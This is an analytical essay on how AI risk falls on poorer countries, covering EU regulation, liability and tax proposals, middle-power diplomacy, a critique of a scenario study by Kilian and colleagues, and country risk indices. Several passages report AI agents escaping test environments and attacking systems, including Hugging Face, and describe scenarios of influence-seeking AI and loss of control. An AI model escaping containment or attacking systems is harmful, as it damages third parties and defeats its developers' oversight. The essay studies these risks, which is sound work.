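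So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

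Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September a European Commission spokesman reminded developers that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" their models. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

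Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she also said that the companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report improves on the voluntary arrangement Australia had during the Medicare breach, but companies still can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

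Lawyers also dispute whether the law covers the agents' attacks, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models on the European market, while many of the agents were running in a developer's internal tests.

Christoph considers the AI Office badly understaffed and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Signatories of an open letter, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

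A recall would only partly protect Europeans. The company could keep running the model in an American data centre, and an agent that escaped from there could still break into a European hospital's computers.

### Could a small market do the same?

A small country has much less leverage over a developer than the EU does. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, with 20% from the EU and 0.1% from Kenya, which is about Kenya's share of the world economy. The developer might spend $200 million a year on a safety measure to keep $10 billion of European sales, but not to keep $50 million of Kenyan sales. If Kenya fined it 3% of worldwide turnover, the fine would be $1.5 billion, or 30 years of Kenyan sales, so the developer would probably leave the country rather than pay.

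Kenya could still require a developer to share the model test results it has already written up for the EU, since sending a copy would take little extra effort. Christoph hopes that other regulators will be able to build on the EU's work in this way. A small country can therefore adopt European standards, though it would struggle to impose stricter ones.

Small countries could also set conditions together, as EU members do. The African Union has 55 member states, but they produce only about 3% of the world's output, so together they would be a much smaller market than the EU.

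### Liability across borders

Suppose an AI agent running in California shuts down a hospital in Malawi. To get compensation, the hospital would have to identify the system, show its operator was at fault, find a court willing to hear the case and collect the money abroad. Tran argues that national liability laws are poorly suited to such cases and looks for better models, including the treaties on nuclear accidents.

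Under the 1960 Paris Convention, which covers mostly European countries, the operator of a nuclear reactor must pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims don't have to work out which supplier or engineer made the mistake, because all claims go to the operator. At least €700 million comes first from the operator's insurance, then €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

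This would suit poor countries, because their citizens wouldn't need expensive experts to prove fault. Insurers might also refuse to cover careless developers. Another of Tran's examples is the fund that compensated people injured by vaccines from COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. It operated even in war zones and countries with weak courts.

The nuclear liability model is hard to apply to AI. A reactor has one operator, but an AI service may combine an American company's model, a Kenyan start-up's changes and a customer's instructions. If the law held the start-up responsible, a large claim would bankrupt it and leave most victims unpaid. If the law held the original developer responsible for everything, the developer would have to pay for crimes by people it had no dealings with. Nuclear operators also remain liable after a terrorist attack, but they can protect a reactor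 with a fence and guards.

Membership would be another problem. China has nuclear reactors but belongs to neither of the two main nuclear liability systems, and an AI treaty without China and the United States would cover very few frontier developers. Tran adds that minimum insurance levels like those in the Paris Convention could exclude poor countries. Public money could also encourage companies to be reckless, since they would keep their profits while taxpayers covered part of the losses.

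Even a successful liability treaty would do little about catastrophic risk. Compensation for a nuclear accident under the layers of the Paris Convention totals €1.5 billion, or €1,500 for each victim of a disaster that killed a million people. Liability is more useful for a case like the hospital in Malawi, where the damage is small enough for someone to pay for it.

### A tax on AI use

Poor countries could also receive compensation for economic harm. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill customers for. If customers in Argentina spent $1 million on taxable AI services, a 10% tax would give the Argentine government $100,000, even if the data centre were in Texas. A tax on profits could fail to raise this money, because companies can record their profits in low-tax countries.

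The tax needs a reliable count of tokens. Under the proposal, the cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures. If that failed, tax officials would charge for the average use of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system from inside. According to the paper, the first two methods still have unsolved problems.

As proposed, the tax would not offset some of the losses it is meant to cover. It would apply only to final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. The Nairobi company that replaced its clerk would therefore owe nothing, and the Kenyan government would not recover the lost tax on his wages. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, so encouraging such models would make the tax harder to collect.

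The main objection is that the United States and China could use their power to stop smaller countries from introducing the tax. *Position* notes that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed large digital companies. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax just before the first payments were due because Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Malawi, which is much poorer than Canada, could hardly resist such pressure alone.

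*Position* replies that a coalition would be harder to intimidate, and that the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition. This hope is reasonable for Europe but less so for countries that depend on American aid or trade. They might do better to charge their ordinary value-added tax on foreign AI services. Many countries already do this for other digital services, and it is a less obvious target for American pressure than a special tax on American AI.

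A government could instead buy shares in AI companies and use the profits to support its citizens. This doesn't require a treaty, but it takes money that poor countries need for other things, and the country where the shares are held could freeze them in a dispute. Proenca also thinks poor countries would do better to help their companies acquire AI-powered machines, because these would make their own economies more productive.

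### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Brazil and Germany are each too small to match the United States or China, but together they could have real influence. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say over AI. Proposals to change this differ mainly in whether middle powers should restrain, compete with or persuade the leading countries.

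*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition whose members would ban dangerous AI research at home, monitor one another, and use trade restrictions to press other countries into joining. Middle powers have some leverage because they make products essential to chip production, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withdrawing military protection, and the coalition would lose much of its leverage if the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea stayed out.

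*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries without frontier developers pool their money, talent and computing power to build advanced AI of their own. Members would no longer depend on American or Chinese companies, and they could insist on seeing how their shared laboratory worked. But the project would cost many billions of dollars, and a new competitor could give the existing developers another reason to hurry. The poorest countries could contribute little, so they would probably have little influence over this laboratory too.

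Governments have so far preferred persuasion, which is cheaper. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the UN and the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and hopes Washington will be more receptive now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The open letter in the same newsletter urges the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Hungary wants outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. If developers gave them real access, outsiders could learn about dangers before a release, but someone would still need the power to act on the findings.

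### The UN, BRICS and the US–China talks

The forums that already exist give outsiders either a seat or influence over developers, but hardly ever both.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; every state in the dialogue | Shared evidence and a hearing | No power over developers |
| BRICS | 11 countries, including China and India | Access to models, training and technology | Little detail about dangers |
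| US–China dialogue | The two leading AI powers | Possible limits on nearly all frontier developers | Everyone else is absent |

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research but doesn't cover military AI. It could help governments that can't afford their own experts and would otherwise have to rely on what companies tell them. But the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, so it may give the panel little attention. Gill and Dhar note that the dialogue, due to meet for the first time in July 2026, gives every country a formal seat.

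BRICS leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic was calling for slower AI progress. Their declaration, quoted in The Irish Times, describes AI as an "immense opportunity" for growth and calls for wider access to it. The leaders mentioned safety and "mitigating potential risks" only in general terms. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further and supported outside checks on AI companies. China, also a BRICS member, has frontier developers of its own, and Xi's offer of models and training would give it more influence over the other members.

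Later that month, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Other countries could benefit a great deal without taking part. For example, a warning that prevented an accidental nuclear war might save billions of people from famine. But the two governments have no obligation to consider anyone else, and they might agree not to attack each other while continuing to spy on third countries. Countries outside the talks could at least ask that their governments be told about any incident that affects them.

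### Are states already obliged to act?

Outsiders might also appeal to existing law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but most accept that the probability isn't zero.
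2. Under the precautionary principle, which is common in environmental law, states shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before they act against serious and irreversible harm.
3. This principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to pollution.
4. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, and not only to avoid killing them.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI that might cause extinction.

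The third step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle means, and some governments deny that it binds them. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish how strict a state's rules must be, so the United States could claim that voluntary agreements with its companies are enough.

A small country could, at low cost, campaign for an International Court of Justice opinion on states' duty to prevent harm from AI. Vanuatu, a Pacific state with about 330,000 people, led a campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the court about climate change. In July 2025 the court answered that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Its opinion isn't binding, but campaigners and national courts can cite it. A similar opinion on AI would take years, which may be too slow, and it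 couldn't force a developer to stop.

### Preparing at home

A government can prepare for disasters without anyone's permission. Estonia keeps copies of its most important public records in a data centre in Luxembourg, so an attack at home wouldn't destroy the only record of who owns a house or receives a pension. A poorer country could start by keeping offline copies and having hospitals practise working on paper for a day. It could also make sure someone is always checking the address where people send security warnings, which Australia failed to do during the Medicare breach.

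Stockpiling food costs more but may still be affordable. A person can survive for a while on about half a kilogram of grain a day, so feeding 10 million people for three months would take 450,000 tonnes. At $300 a tonne, the grain would cost $135 million, plus storage. That is about an eighth of the price of 38,000 AI chips, but more than 1% of yearly output for a country of 10 million people with an average income of $1,000.

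Stored grain, backups and trained nurses are useful whether a disaster starts with an AI system, a criminal, an ordinary virus or a drought, so a government doesn't need to know how likely an AI catastrophe is before paying for them. For the poorest countries, this makes preparedness a better first investment than a national data centre. But three months of grain wouldn't be enough for a nuclear winter that lasted years, and no stockpile would help against extinction or gradual disempowerment.

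### Would faster adoption protect poor countries better?

Many people in poor countries see too little AI as a greater danger than too much. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Bank urged low-income economies to seize a "golden opportunity". The Irish Times reports that developing countries hope to skip stages of development, as they did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landlines everywhere.

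There is a strong argument for this view. Disease and poverty already kill millions of people every year, while an AI catastrophe is uncertain. If AI helps a country grow, the country can pay for better hospitals, stronger defences and more food. Using AI also gives officials practice in recognising its mistakes. The National's commentary *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026) adds that automated supply chains may bypass countries whose customs offices and banks can't connect to them.

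India's government built Bhashini, a translation service, without needing a frontier developer. It handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to The National. A pensioner in Odisha can use it to file a complaint in Odia instead of struggling through a form in Hindi.

Countries can also adopt AI too early. *Nevarnosti prezgodnje avtomatizacije*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, warns of "premature automation", in which countries adopt AI before they have good records, capable institutions and other work for people who lose their jobs. These countries may then export raw data and import systems designed abroad for foreign needs.

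Both sides can be right, because adoption raises exposure but may lower vulnerability. In the earlier cyberattack example, if wider use of AI raised country B's exposure from 30% to 45%, its vulnerability would have to fall from 10% to below 6.7% for the country to become safer. Extra income might make that possible, but only if the government spent some of it on protection.

The risk a country takes on by adopting AI depends largely on what it uses AI for. People can go back to human interpreters and paper forms if Bhashini, India's AI translation platform, fails for a week, but they may be unable to buy food if an AI system that runs all payments does. A poor country could therefore adopt AI quickly for translation, teaching and farm advice, and wait to automate payments or electricity until it has a tested way to run them without AI.

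## What did the study that joined differential risk to the question of control find?

Whether a country should spend first on backups, grain or diplomacy depends partly on how advanced AI develops. Kilian and colleagues compared possible developments in their 2022 study, published in *Futures* in 2023. They measured differential risk between AI futures, not between societies.

Survey respondents rated a very fast rise in AI's abilities, an arms race and influence-seeking AI as the most harmful developments, and cooperation and strict safety standards as the least harmful. These ratings are useful as the opinions of a small group. The four scenarios built on them are much less reliable, because the method doesn't establish which developments could happen together.

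### How general morphological analysis works

General morphological analysis is a way of listing every combination of answers to several open questions and then discarding the combinations that make no sense. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, describes it as a method without numbers. It works roughly like this:

1. Break the problem into its most important open questions, called dimensions.
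2. List the possible answers to each question, called conditions.
3. Choose one condition from each dimension. Every such choice is a configuration, which describes one possible future.
4. Compare the conditions two at a time and judge whether each pair could exist together.
5. Discard every configuration that contains an impossible pair, then explore the rest. For example, fix one condition and see which others are still possible.

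Judging pairs takes much less work than judging whole configurations. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a five-dimension model of Swedish rescue services that has 768 configurations but only 144 pairs to judge.

In a 1990s Swedish study of bomb shelters, one option was to build shelters only in the largest cities, and another was to give everyone shelter of the same quality. These options contradict each other, so the planners could discard every configuration that contained both. According to Ritchey, ruling out impossible pairs like this one typically removes 90% or even 99% of configurations.

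### What Kilian and colleagues did differently

Kilian and colleagues divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions in three classes.

| Class | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technology | How capable AI becomes; how widely it spreads; how fast it improves; what speeds it up; which technical approach works; when it arrives |
| Social setting | How companies and states compete; which class of risk dominates; which technical safety problem is worst |
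| Control | Whether safety techniques keep working; who builds advanced AI; where; how strong international governance is; how strong companies' safety standards are |

They then took five steps:

1. They asked people to rate each condition for its likelihood and its impact, and averaged the answers.
2. They paired the conditions and averaged the scores of the two conditions in each pair.
3. They drew the conditions as a network, with links between those whose scores were strongly correlated.
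4. They used a computer program to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores.
5. They turned the groups into four stories about the future.

The second step departs most from the usual method, which judges whether two conditions could exist together. Kilian and colleagues mainly averaged the two conditions' scores instead. They say they also removed inconsistent pairs, but their example is a condition paired with itself.

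### Who answered?

Only 42 people completed the survey on impact, and 79 completed the one on likelihood. Kilian and colleagues approached universities, AI companies, defence and intelligence analysts, and organisations that study existential risk, and also recruited through online forums on AI safety. Respondents reported their own expertise, and beginners' ratings varied much more than those of experienced people. Unlike the experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, respondents didn't see one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

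In *AI Alternative Futures*, the forum post inviting people to take part, Kilian estimated that each short version of the survey would take less than five minutes. He admitted that the impact questions were vague and asked people simply to choose the best or worst option available. In a later comment, he joked that he was learning a lot about how not to run a survey.

One problem was that the survey worksheet and the forum post describe the impact scale in opposite directions. The worksheet, also called *AI Alternative Futures*, describes it as running from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it, while the post has it running from greatly increasing *risk* to decreasing it. Nobody knows whether anyone confused the two, but a person who did would have given the opposite of the intended answer. If four of the 42 people gave the lowest possible score when they meant the highest,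 the average would fall by almost 0.1.

### How much do the futures differ?

In the published results, a higher impact score means more harm. Excellent safety standards at AI companies scored 0.12, which means respondents thought such standards would make the world much safer.

The gap between the highest and lowest impact scores in a dimension is a simple measure of differential risk between futures. The table includes the five dimensions with the largest gaps and three others.

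| Dimension | Least harmful condition | Most harmful condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Cooperation (0.13) | Arms race (0.86) | 0.73 |
| Speed of progress | Slow (0.20) | Fast takeoff (0.88) | 0.68 |
| Companies' safety standards | Excellent (0.12) | Declining (0.79) | 0.67 |
| Who builds advanced AI | Coalition of states (0.15) | Company or other institution (0.77) | 0.62 |
| International governance | Strong (0.15) | Weak (0.73) | 0.58 |
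| Where it is built | US or EU (0.20) | Asia-Pacific (0.66) | 0.46 |
| Arrival | After more than 40 years (0.34) | In under 20 years (0.78) | 0.44 |
| Worst technical safety problem | Hidden goals learned in training (0.56) | Influence-seeking (0.84) | 0.28 |

"Fast takeoff" means that an AI system about as capable as a person improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Respondents rated this the most harmful condition but gave it a likelihood of 0.45. They considered an arms race (0.67) and influence-seeking (0.65) both harmful and fairly likely.

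Kilian and colleagues were surprised by how likely respondents thought influence-seeking was, but the score is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix describes a future in which AI systems' pursuit of resources is the most widespread and dangerous safety problem, while the worksheet lists only "influence-seeking and deception". Some respondents may therefore have rated the much weaker claim that AI systems would behave this way at all.

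Four of the five largest gaps concern competition, governance or who builds the AI, all of which governments can influence. Kilian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that regulation is unlikely to solve technical problems such as misaligned goals. That view is reasonable, but none of the survey's questions could test it.

The wording of the options probably also affected the gaps. The best option for companies' safety standards nearly describes success, whereas all the options for the worst technical safety problem describe failures. A small gap for technical safety therefore doesn't show that it matters less than governance.

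### Why the averages aren't probabilities

One of the study's pairs combines artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a "competitive takeoff", in which companies and governments race to make rapid progress.

| | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Competitive takeoff | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average for the pair | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The 0.53 cannot be the chance that both AGI and a competitive takeoff will happen, because that chance can't exceed the 0.51 chance of AGI alone. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

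Averaging also gives moderate scores to impossible futures. The "low capability" condition, in which AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, is incompatible with a fast takeoff to superintelligence. Yet their likelihoods, 0.27 and 0.45, average to 0.36. Analysts using Ritchey's method would discard this pair.

The original likelihood scores aren't ordinary probabilities either. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 0.66 to 20–40 years and 0.43 to more than 40 years. These add up to 1.51, and probabilities for separate periods can't add up to more than 1. The periods in the paper's appendix overlap by a few years, but that could explain the excess only if advanced AI had a better than even chance of arriving in those years.

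The scores are better read as a ranking, because people were asked in the forum post to rank conditions from most to least plausible. They ranked 20–40 years highest, but the scores don't measure how likely it was, even if each is divided by 1.51 so that they total 100% (about 28%, 44% and 28%).

### Do the numbers add up?

Kilian and colleagues say repeatedly that the model has 47 conditions, but their table of scores has 46, as does the worksheet. Their own calculation of the number of possible futures also implies 46. It multiplies four dimensions with four conditions each by ten dimensions with three each:

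4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations

4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46 conditions

The number of pairs is a more serious problem. The paper reports 1,120 pairs, supposedly after redundant and inconsistent ones were removed, but 46 conditions can form only 1,035. Excluding the 54 pairs that combine two conditions from the same dimension leaves 981.

The most likely explanation is that the model included three extra conditions. The appendix lists three ways superintelligence might emerge, such as many specialised systems merging into one, and similar labels appear in the network analysis. Adding them as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than reported. But the paper gives no scores for these conditions, so readers can't check what they contributed.

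If this explanation is right, Kilian and colleagues removed almost none of the contradictory pairs, and even the pairing of low capability with fast takeoff stayed in the model. The miscounted condition is a minor error, but leaving in the contradictions defeats the main purpose of the method.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, classify the study as cross-impact analysis, a technique that uses expert forecasts of how events are correlated. That is generous, because the respondents were told to rate each condition on its own and gave no opinion about any pair. At ten seconds each, a small group could have judged all 981 pairs in under three hours, though difficult ones would have taken longer.

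### What does the network show?

Kilian and colleagues calculated correlations between scores. Some were extremely high, such as 0.993 between the scores for when advanced AI arrives and who develops it. Such a close relationship seems unlikely in the real world. The figure more likely reflects how people used the rating scale, or how the paper averaged several conditions into one score for each dimension.

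Kilian and colleagues then used a program that finds tightly linked groups in networks to divide the conditions into two groups. The first includes fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and arrival in under 20 years. The second includes cooperation, strong governance and arrival after more than 40 years. They interpret the first group as faster, centralised futures and the second as slower, more distributed ones.

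A simpler interpretation is that the program may largely have separated what respondents feared from what reassured them. Every condition with a published score has an impact of at least 0.53 in the first group and at most 0.56 in the second. The grouping is evidence about respondents' attitudes, but it doesn't show that a fast takeoff would cause an arms race or that an arms race would cause a fast takeoff.

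### The four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues created the scenarios with a sorting method called k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, and the program places that many centres among the data. It assigns each pair to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its pairs, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose to have four groups, so the data didn't reveal that there are four main futures.

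K-means groups pairs with similar scores, regardless of what the pairs describe. For example, a rapid takeoff that surprises everyone, paired with development in Asia-Pacific, has an average impact of 0.63 and a likelihood of about 0.55. AGI with a competitive takeoff has almost the same scores, so K-means would probably put both pairs in one group, even though the world expects rapid progress in only one of them.

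Kilian and colleagues then assigned conditions to the groups and wrote a story for each:

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inwards and AI improves little, while independent researchers look for a new approach | Cyberattacks and other misuse | After 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | AI advances quickly and giant Western companies gain power at the expense of states | Institutions can't keep up | 2042–2062 |
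| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many connected AI agents adapt to one another and become more capable together | Agents with misaligned goals spread through networks | 2042–2062 |
| Emergence | During an arms race, a secretive programme outside the West suddenly produces a superintelligence | Influence-seeking and other loss of control | Before 2042 |

Emergence scored as somewhat unlikely but very harmful. The other three scored as more likely and less harmful, with Balancing Act the mildest.

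A government could use the scenarios to test its plans, though they aren't predictions and Kilian and colleagues don't present them as such. For example, offline hospital records would be valuable in Balancing Act, where cyberattacks are the main danger, but of little use against the superintelligence in Emergence.

The world of 2026 already has features of several scenarios. American companies lead, as in Accelerating Change. The July attack on Hugging Face by roughly 700 AI agents was a small-scale example of the danger in Shadow Intelligent Networks. American controls on chip exports to China resemble the rivalry in Emergence. A planner who expected one complete scenario to come true could miss this mixture.

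### What counts as control?

Kilian and colleagues use "control" in two senses. One, which they use when discussing AI failures, is people's ability to keep AI systems doing what was intended. HSToday, a homeland security website, similarly describes issues of control as a matter of how AI decisions align with human goals.

In the model, "control" is the name for five dimensions that policy can influence directly. They cover some of the relationships that matter for control over AI, but not all:

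- The question about safety techniques concerns operators' control over their AI systems. The most likely answer, at 0.69, was that highly capable AI would need completely new techniques.
- The question about companies' safety standards concerns whether developers restrain themselves and one another. It doesn't ask whether a state could force them to.
- The question about international governance comes closest to control by affected foreigners. Its strongest option includes safety treaties and inspections like those for nuclear technology.
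- The questions about who builds advanced AI and where describe who has control, not how anyone else could limit it.

Respondents considered strong and weak international governance almost equally likely, at 0.43 and 0.44, but thought weak governance would be far more harmful. This supports the case for treaties, though only as opinion. We can infer much less from it about countries without frontier developers, because an inspection body run entirely by the leading powers could also count as strong governance.

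### Is it safer if the West builds it?

Only one dimension is geographical:

| Where advanced AI is first built | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US or EU | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean | 0.53 | 0.27 |

These scores concern where developers build advanced AI, not where people suffer from it, so they don't show how risk differs between societies. A system built in California might mostly harm people in Somalia, and one built in China might mostly harm people in the United States.

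The regions are also very broad. In the appendix, Japan and Australia count as Western, and "Asia-Pacific" includes Russia and the Middle East. South Korea, India, China and Iran therefore share one score, even though a respondent might have trusted some of them much more than others.

The low score for the West may reflect who answered. Researchers at the US National Intelligence University ran the study and recruited partly from American institutions and English-language forums. The paper doesn't report where respondents lived. People in Beijing might have considered an American breakthrough more dangerous than a Chinese one, and people in Nairobi might have distrusted both.

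Respondents could also have had better reasons than national loyalty. In 2022 much of the published research on AI safety came from Western institutions, and some people may have expected a breakthrough in China to intensify an arms race. The survey had no question about reasons, so we can't tell these explanations apart. A better survey would cover people in many countries, with separate questions about their own security and everyone else's.

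Another score suggests that respondents didn't trust Western developers unconditionally. They gave an impact of 0.77 to advanced AI built by a company or other non-government institution, the worst score in that dimension. If an American company built it, they would therefore be reassured by the location but alarmed that the developer was a company. The average of the two scores, about 0.49, doesn't show this difference.

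The geographical scores also affected the scenarios. Respondents rated development outside the West as more harmful, and Emergence, the most harmful of the four scenarios, is the only one set outside the West. Emergence is not independent evidence that a superintelligence is more likely to escape control in Asia, because the model that produced the scenario used that rating.

### How the timeline looks in 2026

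The respondents' favourite period for the arrival of advanced AI was 20–40 years away, or 2042–2062. They answered before ChatGPT came out.

Forecasts from 2026 range from much earlier dates to similar ones. Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) gives October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports medians of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

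The dates aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ. The study defines advanced AI as AI that can do most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much harder to meet, because it requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. People who expect AI to reach that level in 2050 should expect it to meet the study's definition sooner. The 2042–2062 range therefore looks late today, but these forecasts don't rule it out.

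Respondents rated an earlier arrival of advanced AI as worse, giving an impact of 0.78 to arrival in under 20 years and 0.59 to arrival in 20–40 years. They may have thought that governments and safety researchers would have too little time to prepare. But people who expected advanced AI to come suddenly might also have expected it to come soon, so we can't tell from this difference how much harm an earlier date would cause by itself.

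### From correlations to feedback loops

Kilian's later work pays more attention to causes. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, looks for the conditions that lead to structural risk and sorts them into three categories:

- Existing social pressures can make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- AI can change society in ways that create new dangers. For example, many people believe that algorithms for recommending content have increased political polarisation.
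- Feedback loops can make each problem worse. One country's military AI frightens its rival, which then builds more of its own.

Kilian explains these dangers through the forces of trust, power and incentives, which he traces from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. His account of the chip dispute shows how these forces interact. The Chinese government's efforts to share civilian technology with its army increased American distrust, and the United States restricted chip sales. According to Kilian, the restrictions then encouraged a black market and faster development of Chinese chips, which could cause still more distrust.

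The danger of such a loop depends on how strongly each country reacts. Suppose that whenever one country adds $1 billion to its spending on military AI, its rival adds $0.5 billion, the first country responds with half of that, and so on. The increases eventually add up to $2 billion. If each increase is 80% as large as the one before, the total is $5 billion. If each is at least as large as the one before, spending keeps growing until something else stops it.

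No one has measured these reactions for advanced AI. Kilian proposes a Structural Risk Index and computer simulations to study them, but a simulation would need plausible figures for how strongly governments react to one another. Some reactions might weaken the loop. For example, fear of an arms race could lead two governments to negotiate.

In the later paper, Kilian also says slightly more about countries that depend on others. Kilian points out that a state that builds an open-source model into its defence systems depends on the developer's safety standards, and so do other countries connected to those systems, even if they never chose the model. This begins to describe differential risk between societies, but Kilian doesn't estimate which countries would suffer most.

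## How well can indices and surveys rank countries by AI risk?

Several published indices rank countries on AI, but none estimates which countries would suffer most from it. They mostly measure how ready a country is to use AI or how many rules and institutions it has to govern it. Opinion surveys measure how worried people are, not how much risk they face. Countries can be compared by risk, but a credible comparison would give rough estimates with wide ranges for each hazard rather than a single overall ranking.

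### Building a composite index

A composite index turns many measurements into one score per country. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They choose indicators, such as the share of people online or the number of AI laws.
2. They put the indicators on a common scale. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest country 1, and places the others between them: score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).
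3. They decide how much weight each indicator gets.
4. They combine the weighted scores, usually by averaging.

Suppose internet use ranges from 10% in the least connected country to 100% in the most connected. A country where 55% of people are online scores (55 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.5. If the least connected country then reached 40%, the score of the country at 55% would drop to 0.25, even though its own internet use hadn't changed. Scores on this scale show where a country stands among the others rather than how safe it is.

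### A model from disaster relief

INFORM Risk is an index that aid organisations use to compare countries' risk of humanitarian crises. It is the best existing model for an AI risk index because it includes the hazard as well as the country's preparations. The Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, from the European Commission's science service, divides risk into three dimensions:

- Hazard and exposure covers how likely people are to face natural hazards, such as cyclones, and human-made ones, such as conflict.
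- Vulnerability covers social and economic conditions that make the harm worse, including poor access to health care.
- Lack of coping capacity covers weak institutions and infrastructure.

The formula is:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

This is a geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. On INFORM's scale of 0 to 10, a country that scores 6 on every dimension gets a risk score of 6. A country that scores 9, 9 and 2 gets about 5.5, but an ordinary average would give it 6.7 and rank it as the riskier of the two. The Joint Research Centre multiplies the scores so that a zero in any dimension means no risk.

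A country with an INFORM score of 6 doesn't necessarily face twice the harm of a country with a 3, because the scores aren't probabilities or death rates. INFORM also doesn't cover AI hazards. But its vulnerability and coping scores deliberately use indicators that don't depend on the type of disaster, so researchers could use them for AI and concentrate on the missing hazard scores.

That shortcut would cause some errors, because vulnerability depends partly on the hazard. Somalia's dependence on mobile money, for example, matters far more in a cyberattack than in a drought.

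### What the AI indices measure

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies, with data as of 2023. It is the simple average of a country's scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. According to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, Singapore, Denmark and the United States are among the highest scorers, while China ranks 31st and India 72nd. Most of the top scorers are high-income countries, though the World Bank notes that Rwanda scores better than some countries with far greater resources.

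The index measures readiness to adopt AI, which can increase risk. For example, a country gains points for internet use, mobile payments and the free movement of people, but wider internet use increases exposure to cyberattacks, and free movement helps an epidemic spread.

The index also lacks overall scores for some of the places a risk analyst would most want to know about. Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan have none because too little data exists for them. Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, has none either. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, partly because several indicators record people's perceptions.

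The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether 135 governments protect people's rights when they govern and use AI. This second edition covers activity from November 2023 to September 2025. Norway ranked first and Italy second. The average score was about 55 out of 100 in developed countries and 27 in developing ones. Many policies may not have been put into practice, since researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases.

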